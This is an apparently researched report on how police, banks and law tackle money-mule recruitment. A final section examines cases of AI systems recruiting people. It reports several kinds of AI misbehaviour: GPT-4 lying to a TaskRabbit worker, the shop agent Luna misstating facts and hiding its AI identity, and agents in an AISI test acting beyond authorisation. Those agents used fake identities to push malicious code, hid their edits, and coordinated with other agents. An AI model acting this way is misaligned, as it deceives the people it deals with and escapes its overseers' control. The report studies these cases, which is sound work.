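These counts depend on how much effort police and banks put in. The 2017 edition lasted five days, according to *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017), a notice from the Spanish banking association AEB. The next edition ran for three months and found more than 1,500 mules, about twice as many, according to EU Reporter's *#DontBeAMule* (2018). Because the second operation ran so much longer, the increase does not show that muling doubled in a year.

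Later changes are harder to interpret. Between 2021 and 2023 the number of participating banks grew sevenfold, yet police identified 41 per cent fewer mules. They also identified 46 per cent more recruiters, which makes it harder to read the fall in mules as a success. Europol lists Germany, Belgium and Finland as participants for 2021 but not for 2022 or 2023, and losing a country as large as Germany could account for part of the fall.

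The ratio of mules to recruiters is also a poor guide to how gangs work. It fell from about 57 in 2021 to about 23 in 2023, but this doesn't show that each recruiter was using fewer mules, because the ratio depends heavily on how far police follow each case beyond the account holder. Police can find a mule easily because the bank knows its customer's name and address, but the mule may know the recruiter only as a voice on the phone or a false name in a messaging app. In 2017, when the organisers of EMMA had just begun to target recruiters as well as mules, the ratio was about 13.

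The share of identified mules who are arrested varies just as much. The 2,469 arrests in Europol's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) equal 28 per cent of the mules identified that year, compared with 9 per cent in the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* (2023). National police forces decide whom to arrest, so a change in which forces took part, or in their policies, could produce a difference this large without any change in the mules.

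EMMA also intercepts only a small share of the money that mules launder. In 2021, police and banks across 27 countries prevented losses of €67.5 million in 11 weeks. If mules launder £10 billion a year in the UK, as the National Crime Agency estimates, they would have laundered about £2.1 billion there in that time.

Europol's announcements do not show whether the operation reduces recruitment, because they do not compare how many new mules appeared afterwards in countries that took part and in similar countries that did not. They do show that police can identify hundreds of recruiters. This could matter more than arresting mules, since a recruiter in custody cannot recruit replacements. Eurojust (2025) describes one such case, in which Romanian, French and British authorities broke up a group that had recruited hundreds of mules and made at least €3 million, mainly from fake business emails.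 British police arrested seven suspects, and the Romanian authorities took preventive measures against 13 more. Breaking up one group would reduce recruitment for long only if no other gang took over its business.

### How banks find mule accounts

A bank can see what happens in a customer's account, though not the job advertisement the customer answered. A large payment from a stranger that leaves again almost at once is a warning sign in itself. Esoimeme (2020), in *Identifying and reducing the money laundering risks posed by individuals*, advises banks to check which countries the money comes from and goes to, and to watch for frequent large cash deposits followed by wire transfers. Esoimeme also advises banks to concentrate on newcomers to the country, students, and people who are unemployed or in financial hardship. Recruiters target these groups, but nearly everyone in them is honest,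 and Esoimeme accepts that banks have to balance such checks against customers' rights and access to banking.

None of these signs would have exposed Linda quickly, because her small payments looked like a freelancer's earnings.

Banks can learn more from the links between accounts. Suppose one account receives money from a fraud victim and sends it to four others, which all pay it into a sixth. Each account may look ordinary by itself, but the pattern is suspicious. A bank can see the whole pattern only if it holds all six accounts. The company that runs the payment system can see every transfer, but it knows much less about the people making them.

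BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes Project Hertha, which tested how much this wider view would help. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, ran it with the Bank of England. No suitable set of real payments existed, so the researchers used AI models to generate artificial data, with 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions over a year. They added 2,000 money-laundering schemes based on published reports and expert advice, so that about 1 per cent of the accounts were illicit.

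The schemes followed ten patterns. The researchers trained detection models on seven of them, using the first nine months of data. They then tested whether the models could find illicit accounts in the remaining three months and, separately, whether they could detect the three patterns left out of training. Each model flagged the 1 per cent of accounts it scored as riskiest.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Known patterns | New patterns | All patterns |
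|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

Adding the payment system's scores raised the overall share modestly, from 44 to 49 per cent. The scores helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks, and much less with schemes that used few accounts and combined transfers with cash, which is roughly how Evil Corp's mules worked. Network analysis is therefore probably better at finding large laundering networks than at finding someone in the first week of a fake job.

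The results also suggest that a gang needs fewer accounts if it changes its methods. Banks working alone missed 48 per cent of the accounts in familiar schemes and 67 per cent of those in new ones. At those rates, a gang that wanted 100 accounts to escape detection would need about 208 with a familiar pattern and about 149 with a new one. These figures are rough, because the data were artificial and the new patterns may simply have been harder to detect.

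Looking for anything unusual, instead of for known patterns, worked badly as a way for banks to keep up. On payment-system data, models without past cases to learn from found 6 per cent of the illicit accounts, while models trained on confirmed cases found 39 per cent. A bank's detection system therefore depends on investigators to confirm cases. Mules who hand over their messages from the recruiter may help the system recognise the next person hired in the same way.

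Less is public about how well real systems perform. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has developed a detection system called MuleHunter.AI. In The Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month* (2025), the bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said the system had a good success rate. The monthly total in that headline is larger than the number of mules police identified in any EMMA edition in the table, which again shows how much such counts depend on who is looking and with what tools. Readers also can't tell from the total how many of the flagged customers were innocent, how many mules the system missed, or whether banks froze the accounts before the money had gone.

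An Indian member of parliament later asked how many mule accounts banks had identified and frozen in the past three years. The government replied that MuleHunter.AI was running in 26 banks but gave no number of accounts, according to the text reproduced in TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* (2026). In answer to the member's question about bank staff, the minister confirmed that police in Surat had arrested eight current and former RBL Bank employees in July 2025 for allegedly helping to find mule accounts in return for money. Software that looks for suspicious customers is less useful if bank employees are working with the recruiter.

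### Making the mule's bank pay

Mule accounts create an incentive problem like the one Moore and Clayton found with mule-recruitment websites, which no bank tried to remove. When a scammer persuades someone to send money, the victim complains to their own bank, but the mule is usually a customer of another bank. That second bank is best placed to spot the mule, but it used to have less reason to try.

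The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) changed this on 7 October 2024. Banks and other payment firms now have to refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, according to the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026), so if a victim sends £10,000 to a mule, the mule's bank can lose £5,000. Before the rule, many large banks had refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, but they had not faced a charge of this size for receiving the money.

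The PSR commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) estimates that the value of these scams fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The last two rows of the table below compare 2023 with 2025, and the others compare the periods before and after the rule.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
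| Scam payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Annual losses on payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Annual losses on payments to crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

Many firms told the evaluators that they had begun to monitor incoming payments more closely or had paid outside companies to help identify mule networks. Several said they had tightened their checks on people opening accounts. According to the technical volume by Frontier Economics, some also froze entire accounts, even when they thought the holder was an unwitting mule. One firm that had refunded victims before the rule said it would not have made major changes to how it dealt with mules at that time without the rule.

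The best evidence that the rule worked comes from differences between firms. Before the rule, scam money's share of incoming payments was 25 to 40 times as high at the worst firms as at the best. The five firms with the highest shares then cut them by 52 to 94 per cent, while none of the five with the lowest shares cut theirs by more than 23 per cent. This is what one would expect if the firms with the most to lose tried hardest.

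The fall may have other explanations. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next by chance, and some may have been catching up with their competitors anyway. Within weeks of the rule, the government also gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments, and the PSR extended a service that checks whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, the evaluators had no comparison group. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was at least partly responsible for the fall. The PSR goes further and attributes a drop of nearly 35,000 scams to its policy.

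Even if the rule caused the whole fall, the evaluation measured fraud, not how many people became mules. A gang's need for mules probably depends more on how many payments it has to receive than on how large they are. The number of scam payments fell by only 12 per cent, and it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, when scammers were taking smaller sums. Sending banks also stopped some scams by warning the victim. Those warnings don't deter anyone from becoming a mule, so they reduce recruitment only if the gang then has less money to move.

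Once a payment reached a mule's account, the mule usually still succeeded. Sending firms reported that receiving firms had returned money worth 16 per cent of the value of claims. This figure excludes payments that banks blocked before they arrived, but it suggests that gangs are far from the point at which only one mule in 16 gets the money out.

The rule also has a gap because it splits the refund only between the victim's bank and the bank that first received the payment. Some mules receive money from another mule instead of from the victim, into what banks call "second-generation" mule accounts. The banks that hold these accounts appear to owe nothing, which may be one reason firms reported fewer new measures against onward transfers than against incoming payments.

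Firms still share too little information to keep a mule out of the banking system. One smaller firm told Frontier Economics that it could block a suspect, but the suspect could then open an account elsewhere, a cycle it called "endless." Attempts to make data sharing compulsory have stalled. Sharing helps little until most firms take part, and small firms may pay more to join than they expect to gain.

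### What the law expects a mule to know

Whether an unwitting money mule commits a crime depends on the law that applies, although Europol warns that "Ignorance is not an excuse" and AEB tells readers that even unwitting mules are committing a crime. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person commits the main money-laundering offences only if they know or suspect that the money comes from crime. The police may still investigate a mule who suspected nothing, and a court may not believe the mule's account.

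Singapore went further in 2023, when its parliament created offences of rash and negligent money laundering after prosecutors had found it hard to prove what mules knew. Broadly, someone acts rashly if they are aware of a real risk that the money comes from crime and carry on regardless, and negligently if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

If Josh had ignored his doubts and sent the money, he might have been guilty under either British or Singaporean law. Linda suspected nothing until the sixth day, which would protect her under the British test. A Singaporean court could ask instead whether a reasonable person would have wondered why a translation agency needed her bank account.

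A negligence offence makes it easier to convict mules, but it is unlikely to deter someone who believes they were hired as a translator. It is more likely to influence people who have doubts and are looking for a reason to ignore them, because saying they didn't ask no longer helps them in court. It could also deter unwitting recruits if enough people learn through publicity that using a personal account for an employer's money is a warning sign.

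### Awareness campaigns and police notices

The main international campaign is #DontBeAMule, which Europol and the banks launched with the 2017 edition of EMMA. The material was available in 19 languages that year and in 26 by 2022. India's central bank has run its own campaign on television, in print, online and by text message. This shows how widely the organisers spread the warning, but not whether it led anyone to turn down a recruiter.

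In the Ipsos poll of March 2024, more than six years after the #DontBeAMule campaign began, fewer than half of people in the UK recognised the money transfer agent's job as illegal. The campaign may still have helped, since the figure could have been lower before it, but checking this would require answers to the same question from 2017.

The content of a warning matters as well as its reach. In a 2022 announcement, Europol asked readers whether anyone had ever wanted their help to transfer money, and listed three kinds of people who might ask: an online friend or love interest, someone offering easy money, and someone who could not use their own bank account. Linda could truthfully have said no to all three. The European Banking Federation's *422 arrested and 4,031 money mules identified in global crackdown* (2020) mentions fake job offers and gives "money transfer agents" as an example,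 but Linda's job title didn't mention money. A campaign aimed at people like her would do better to repeat Report Fraud's rule that no legitimate company asks to use an employee's personal account, because that rule applies whatever the job is called.

The film experiment by Kingston and colleagues is the most encouraging result for education, despite its lack of a comparison group. It also suggests that a campaign could measure what people do when a recruiter writes to them, instead of asking what they remember. Bekkers and colleagues showed that researchers can run a fake recruitment advertisement safely. Researchers could show a warning to people in randomly chosen towns, then run the advertisement everywhere. The difference in clicks between towns with and without the warning would measure its effect.

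Police can also warn individual mules. A cease-and-desist notice tells someone that police suspect criminal money has passed through their account, and that they may be prosecuted if they carry on. This is cheaper than a trial and less harsh on someone who has been deceived. It also makes a repeat offence easier to prove, because a mule who has signed for the notice can hardly claim ignorance.

A notice can prevent only later transfers, so its value depends on how often recruiters use the same person again. For a mule who gets a single transfer, as most of those Krebs interviewed did, the notice would arrive too late. But most of the activities in the Home Office survey happened more than once, so an early notice could stop further payments in those cases, though the recruiter could still find a replacement. A police force with more suspected mules than it could visit in a week might choose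 at random whom to warn first, then check whether those still waiting moved more money than those already warned. This would show whether notices stop people from muling again, which can't be learned from counting the notices delivered.

### Whether recruiters changed their methods

Recruiters have changed their methods since 2017, but only some of the changes look like responses to police and banks. The European Banking Federation reported in 2020 that recruiters were increasingly using social media and instant messaging. Potential recruits were also spending more time there, so recruiters might have moved even if nobody had policed the old job sites.

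Some methods that the European Banking Federation reported in 2023 are more clearly ways around a particular check. Criminals were using AI to create false identities that could pass a bank's online checks on new customers. Others posed as bank officials, visited elderly people at home to copy their identity documents, and persuaded them to open new accounts. A third group gave young people gift cards to buy electronic goods, which the criminals then sold online, so the mule handled purchases instead of bank transfers. These are investigators' observations, and the federation doesn't give figures for how common each method was or say when it began.

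False identities matter most for recruitment because a gang that can open accounts in invented names doesn't need to deceive a jobseeker. Stricter bank checks could therefore reduce the number of people recruited without reducing the number of mule accounts. Better identity checks could also increase recruitment, since they would make a real person with a genuine passport more valuable to a gang.

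The British figures suggest that scammers also changed the route payments took. Losses on payments abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled by 2025. Most of the people Frontier Economics consulted believed scammers were adjusting their tactics to the refund rule, which does not cover such payments. The £39 million increase in losses on payments abroad is smaller than the £73 million fall in domestic scams, so the scams did not simply move abroad, although the figures come from different data and are not strictly comparable. The rule does not cover payments to crypto exchanges either, but losses on them had been growing since early 2023, before the PSR settled the rule's details.

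Gangs could need fewer mules in Britain if victims pay into foreign accounts or buy cryptocurrency and send it to them. Payments into a foreign account still require an account holder in that country, while a gang that receives cryptocurrency may not need a mule until it turns the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Muling could therefore fall in Britain while rising elsewhere, and British figures would not include the rise.

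Recent cases show gangs using alternatives to hiring someone with a bank account. In July 2026 Spanish police broke up a network that had defrauded victims of €140 million. SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) reports that the network used at least 800 bank accounts and 120 business accounts but only 67 outside mules. That is about 12 bank accounts for every outside mule, so the network must have had other ways of getting accounts. The investigation began with signs of money laundering at 19 associated companies.

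Police in Latvia arrested 11 suspected mules and couriers in October 2026. One was a man of pension age who, police said, had collected cash from victims of an investment fraud and carried some of it abroad. Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) reports that he said a foreign company had offered him a job, he had never met his employer, and he received his instructions remotely. If he is telling the truth, fake job offers can recruit people to carry cash as well as to forward bank transfers. Checks on his bank account would not have exposed him, because the money never passed through it. But criminals used cash couriers long before banks had detection software, so the case does not show that better software drove this gang to use one.

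There is very strong evidence that police and banks catch mules, but only weak and indirect evidence that they reduce recruitment. The best evidence of a reduction comes from the UK refund rule. Fraud fell most at the firms that had received the most scam money, which supports Florêncio and Herley's argument that a shortage of usable mules limits what thieves can earn. This is also some evidence against the prediction that recruiters would quickly get around any new bank check, although one year is a short test and some of the fraud moved abroad. There is much less evidence that arrests and campaigns reduce recruitment, mainly because their organisers have published totals without a comparison.

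The price of a mule would be a better indicator of how hard recruitment is than the number caught. If a new check or a wave of arrests made mules scarcer, recruiters would have to offer them more, and thieves would have to pay recruiters more for each one. The known commissions are too few and too varied to show a trend. Linda's contract gave her 3 per cent of each payment, while Suzanne kept 25 per cent. But banks and police already interview thousands of mules, and they could ask each one what the recruiter promised. A lasting rise in those offers after a new measure would be evidence that recruitment had become harder, even if arrests stayed the same.

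## What has happened when AI systems recruited people

Police and banks have dealt with tens of thousands of money mules, but AI systems have only recently become able to recruit people. A case would fully match the mule analogy if an AI system with a harmful aim of its own hired a person who did not know what the work was for. The best-documented cases each have some of these elements. In the earliest one, people also did much more of the work than press accounts suggested.

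### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published an excerpt from a safety test by ARC Evals, a research group now called METR. The group was studying whether an AI system could get money, rent servers and run new copies of itself. A system that tried this would soon run into CAPTCHA puzzles, which GPT-4 could not solve because it could not process images.

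Boing Boing (2023) retold the excerpt as a series of steps, none of which mentions a researcher. GPT-4 goes to TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, and asks a freelancer to solve a CAPTCHA. The freelancer asks, half joking, whether the customer is a robot. GPT-4 reasons that it should not reveal this, claims to have a vision impairment, and gets the answer.

*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' own record of the test, includes the missing details. The idea of hiring somebody came from the prompt, which told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The testers supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher described each page to it in text and typed and clicked as it directed.

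GPT-4 wrote the job description, which offered $20 and accurately explained what 2Captcha was, and picked a worker from the site's list. The worker opened the account within minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to pass it to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher deleted that step and wrote in its place that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then returned to the chat, apologised for the bother and sent a screenshot.

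The worker solved that puzzle and asked about robots only after a second one appeared. GPT-4 came up with the vision impairment by itself, but the testers had given it a false name to use, so some deception was part of the set-up. The worker accepted the explanation and solved the second puzzle. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip on a bill of $28.64. But the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test to avoid pressing the worker further.

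ARC Evals allowed this much help on purpose, to explore what slightly more capable models might manage. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, also corrects the press version and stresses that the model chose to lie. It concludes that GPT-4 was fully capable of getting people to do things for it. That is a lot to infer from one worker on one evening, especially since a researcher had to suggest asking the worker for more help.

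We can learn at least as much from the worker's question as from the lie. The worker noticed something odd, asked about it, and carried on after getting a plausible answer. A plausible answer also reassured Adam, the mule who asked where the money came from. An AI system may not need to prevent suspicion if it can answer the first question well.

The test has two of the three elements. GPT-4 hired a person, who knew the task but not its purpose or that an AI had set it. The aim, however, came from the testers.

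### How an AI agent staffed a shop

By 2026 agents could use job sites without a researcher to click for them. Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what they can do, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna up to $100,000 to run it. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April and sells books, candles, granola and board games. The fullest account of how it got its staff is NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*

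Luna set the pay for a "Store Operations Associate", wrote the advertisement, and posted it on Indeed. It told NBC News by email that more than 100 people had applied, but this figure may be unreliable, because Luna falsely claimed in another email to NBC News that it had signed the shop's lease. Luna rejected many applicants at once, including students looking for part-time work, on the grounds that they had no retail experience.

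Andon Labs staff said that Luna interviewed about 20 people over Google Meet, with its camera off. The interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, according to RetailWire, and Luna did most of the talking. About half of the interviewees got an offer. Lukas Petersson, a company founder, told ABC News that some offers came after about three minutes (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). Luna hired two people for the opening.

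Accounts differ on whose idea it was to hire anyone. Blooloop quotes Andon Labs as saying that the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them", and Petersson told ABC News much the same. But NBC News reports that the company's initial instructions to Luna included hiring an employee before the shop opened. If so, people told Luna to hire, as they had told GPT-4. Luna did choose the applicants without help, according to the founders, who told ABC News that they only observed the hiring.

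People also did more for the shop than its publicity suggests. Andon Labs staff opened Luna's bank and email accounts, signed the lease, and still approve its larger purchases. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, denies that there is a team of engineers "pulling levers behind a curtain". One staff member, Leah Stamm, had to be at the shop at eight on a Sunday morning because Luna had booked an internet installation without asking whether she was free.

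Andon Labs repeated the experiment in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona runs a café. A staff member told Euronews (2026) that Mona advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn and held phone interviews. Mona hired two people, according to NDTV's *This Stockholm Cafe Is Completely Run By An AI Manager*. The second case makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but the same company set up both and had an interest in showing that its agents could hire.

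Linda was applying for jobs on the same two sites when she answered the fake offer of translation work. An agent with a real vacancy can evidently complete every step that mule recruiters copy, from the advertisement to the offer. This doesn't show that an agent could do the same with a fake vacancy, because Luna had a real shop to describe, and an applicant who looked it up would have found an address.

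### When people learned that the boss was an AI

Luna did not mention in its job advertisement that the manager was an AI, and told applicants only if they asked. Andon Labs puts this a little more mildly on its website, writing that Luna disclosed it when asked but "didn't always lead with it". When an Andon Labs employee asked why, Luna replied that disclosure "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

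That guess was reasonable. In a survey that Fortune (2026) reported in May, 38 per cent of job candidates had at some point withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12 per cent said they would. The share who would leave any one application is probably smaller, because the survey counts anyone who had ever withdrawn. But even if half of Luna's applicants had left on learning that they were dealing with an AI, about 50 would have remained for two jobs. An agent that needs only a few people could therefore disclose that it is an AI and still find enough of them.

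The applicants seem to have learned that Luna was an AI during their interviews, if not before. NBC News reports that several were wary of being interviewed by an AI, and that one was confused about why Luna would not show its face. Felix Johnson, who took one of the jobs, had been suspicious from the start because Indeed carries many AI scams, but he left the interview "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised". Nobody has published how many applicants dropped out because of Luna, so those who later spoke to the press may have been the ones who minded least.

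A painter whom Luna commissioned to do a mural learned much later that Luna was an AI. Luna had written to several local artists through the review site Yelp and attached its design, a smiling moon. The painter told NBC News that the whole thing had felt "a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna. They avoid AI on principle but finished the mural. They described the situation as demoralising and asked for anonymity in case Luna retaliated.

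If someone who opposes AI will complete a job for one, telling workers that their employer is an AI may not deter many of them. This gives only limited support to part of the view that an ordinary job offer is enough, because the painter had already spent time on the job by then and the mural was harmless. Someone who felt the same unease about an errand with no obvious purpose would have had more reason to stop.

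The painter's suspicion also points to a practical weakness, which is that Luna made mistakes a person would not. It offered to visit one artist's studio, although it has no body, and it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with a drop-down menu of countries. An AI system that was hiding something would have to avoid such mistakes with every person it contacted. In both the TaskRabbit test and the mural commission, the customer's behaviour raised doubts, whereas Josh began to doubt his fake job because the products never arrived.

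Luna was also a lax manager. One employee came in late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but had lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had. A plan that depended on timing would have gone badly under Luna. Evil Corp, by contrast, seems to have screened out unreliable mules in advance.

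Later agents may not have these failings. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was cheaper and less capable than Anthropic's best model at the time, and newer models have since surpassed both. The shop is better evidence of what an agent could already do in early 2026 than of the limits of agents.

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of everyone who works at Andon Market, and it gives them guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added "For now" (Fortune, 2026). People at the company also reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out. If the shop broke the law, the authorities would know whom to pursue, unlike in the cases Krook worries about.

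The work was lawful. Johnson waters plants, handles stock and greets customers, and he knows that the purpose is to help the shop sell its goods. Luna withheld only the boss's identity, and learning it did not change what the job was for. The Andon Market case therefore has only one of the three elements, a person hired by an AI.

### Listings on a marketplace for AI agents

Workers on RentAHuman, the marketplace for AI agents, usually cannot find out who set the agent's goal, whereas everyone at Andon Market can. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the first one appeared.

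Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through programmatic channels. In 52 of the 99 cases the poster's software used an access key issued by the marketplace. The other 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The marketplace labelled all 99 posters as human.

A job posted through a programmatic channel was not necessarily posted by an AI acting by itself. A person can write a short program that posts a hundred identical jobs, or can approve each step that an agent proposes. Software-posted jobs can also be missed, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a person using the website. The 99 listings are therefore a minimum for the number that software posted, not a count of those that an AI decided to post.

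Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names, one of them "Claude". Other posters reused the same text with small changes. Some wanted workers' results sent to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which makes sense for a program but not for a person. These signs make it very likely that software posted the jobs. But a fraudster's script would leave most of the same signs, and Mehta and Deshkumar accept that they cannot rule out a human operator.

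An account called "Cursor Agent" is the most likely case of an agent hiring on its own initiative. It posted seven listings for software and design work, apparently from inside a coding program. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the developer using the program may not have known about the listings. If they are right, an AI system hired, or tried to hire, people without permission, though for the kind of work its user was already doing.

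Excluding two joke listings that offered about a million dollars each, the median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the jobs paid less than $10. The two researchers read every listing separately, compared their judgements, and sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk |
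| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The classes add up to 35 listings, but the paper also reports that simple screening rules caught 51 abusive ones. Mehta and Deshkumar do not explain the difference. They twice counted a listing in two classes, but that would make the total of the classes too high, not too low. About 12 or 17 per cent of the listings were abusive, depending on which figure is right.

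Even the lower figure depends on a broad definition of abuse. The researchers counted the request for a cold Pepsi in Barcelona as security-relevant because an agent that can send a person to a given door at a given minute could use that ability for something worse. Reconnaissance is the largest class, and seven of its 12 listings came from one automated system that had workers make phone calls and report what they learned. Nobody has shown that the system's owner meant any harm. Another, more worrying listing asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

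We can learn little about unwitting help from the listings that are easiest to recognise as abuse, because the applicants could recognise it too. A listing for bulk email accounts drew 87 applications, a request for help with one-time passcodes drew 79, and one from the poster who wanted a stand-in for job interviews drew 72, compared with a median of 29 for all listings. Those applicants may not have known what crime the work would serve, but the advertisement for the stand-in asked for "discretion and confidentiality at all times", which is hard to mistake for ordinary office work. They resemble the freelancers in Motoyama and colleagues' study, who knowingly sold rule-breaking work.

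Some listings hid their purpose, such as the calls to the library, but nobody knows whether those purposes were harmful. The data therefore include people who would probably help with something they could see was wrong, and people who would help without knowing why, but no confirmed case of someone helping with a hidden harm.

### Why so few places were filled

The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can ask for hundreds of workers. Mehta and Deshkumar report in one table that workers filled 0.8 per cent of these places. Elsewhere they report 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 per cent. They also give two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. The smaller total is probably right, because it matches the sum of the figures for each channel.

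On any of these figures, the marketplace had at least two applications for every place but very few recorded hires. Places stayed empty because requesters did not take applicants on, not because people refused to work for AI agents. Some requesters had perhaps posted a job to try out a new website, and others may have found no suitable applicants.

Some requesters also seem to have got work done without hiring anyone. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. One researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Reshipping gangs similarly dropped their recruits just before payday, though only after the recruits had handled parcels for a month.

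These figures support the first step in the argument that unwitting help is easy to get, which is that many people will apply for a strange job from an unknown employer at short notice. They leave the rest of the argument open, because applying takes a minute, much like clicking on the fake mule advertisements that Bekkers and colleagues ran, and commits the applicant to nothing. The data also don't include private messages between workers and requesters, so they can't show how many people asked what a job was for, or what answer they got.

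The marketplace was also too new to conclude much from the low number of hires. More than half of the listings were posted in its first five days, many of them probably because of curiosity and publicity. After that, the share posted through programmatic channels fell to about 24 per cent as more people began to post through the website.

Only 14 listings required the worker to be physically present, so there is little evidence yet about errands at a particular address.

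### Agents that tried to deceive a software maintainer

In July 2026, AI agents sought strangers' help with something plainly harmful, without being told to and without hiring anyone. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes what happened. AISI had set agents a cyber security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not authorised against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

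Most of the actions belonged to a long effort by one agent to insert malicious code into open-source software. Anyone may propose changes to the software, but only its maintainers can approve them. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

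It also sent people messages and files in the hope that they, or their AI coding tools, would run its code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI ran the tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access for the agents and without the filters that developers normally use to block cyber attacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI has not established whether the agent understood that the people were real, and cautions that the behaviour may be rare elsewhere.

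Whether this counts as the AI's own aim depends on whether one counts a means to an end as an aim. The agent was trying to complete a task that people had set, but nobody had asked it to attack a public software project, and its developers and users did not intend it to. The case is similar to Krook's example of the user who asks for money and gets a pyramid scheme.

The refusal is encouraging, but a maintainer is unusually hard to fool because checking proposed changes is part of the job, and the harmful code was there to read. Someone paid to phone a library has no reason to look for a hidden attack and sees nothing that would reveal one. The maintainer was more like a recruit asked to set fire to a warehouse, because a competent person could see from the task itself that something was wrong.

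The maintainer's refusal also didn't lead AISI to the agent. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI does not mention any warning from the people the agent contacted. Those people had seen suspicious accounts on the developer site GitHub, with nothing to connect the accounts to a government laboratory. This fits the earlier argument that a helper who notices something wrong may block one attempt without exposing the plan behind it.

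An agent left public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This suggests that an AI system might not always look for human help. If a task doesn't require a body or legal identity, another AI may be easier to recruit than a stranger who might ask questions.

### Whether any case has all three elements

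| Case | Harmful aim of the AI's own | A hired person | Ignorance of the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on TaskRabbit | No, testers set the task | Yes | Yes |
| Andon Market | No | Yes | No, only of who the boss was |
| RentAHuman listings | Unknown | Few recorded | Unknown |
| AISI's test | Arguably, as a means to a set task | No | The agent tried to deceive people |

People have observed each of the three elements separately, but none of these cases combines them all. An AI system hiring an unwitting helper for a harmful aim of its own therefore remains a prediction.

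A complete case would be hard to recognise, which makes the absence of one weaker evidence against the prediction. Identifying one requires knowing both what the worker did and what the AI system was trying to achieve. ARC Evals and AISI could reconstruct their cases because they held the agents' records. Mehta and Deshkumar had only the advertisements, and a worker would have only the advertisement and some messages. If an agent had used RentAHuman to prepare something harmful in February 2026, its listing might well have looked like the request to phone a library, and the researchers could not have told the two apart.

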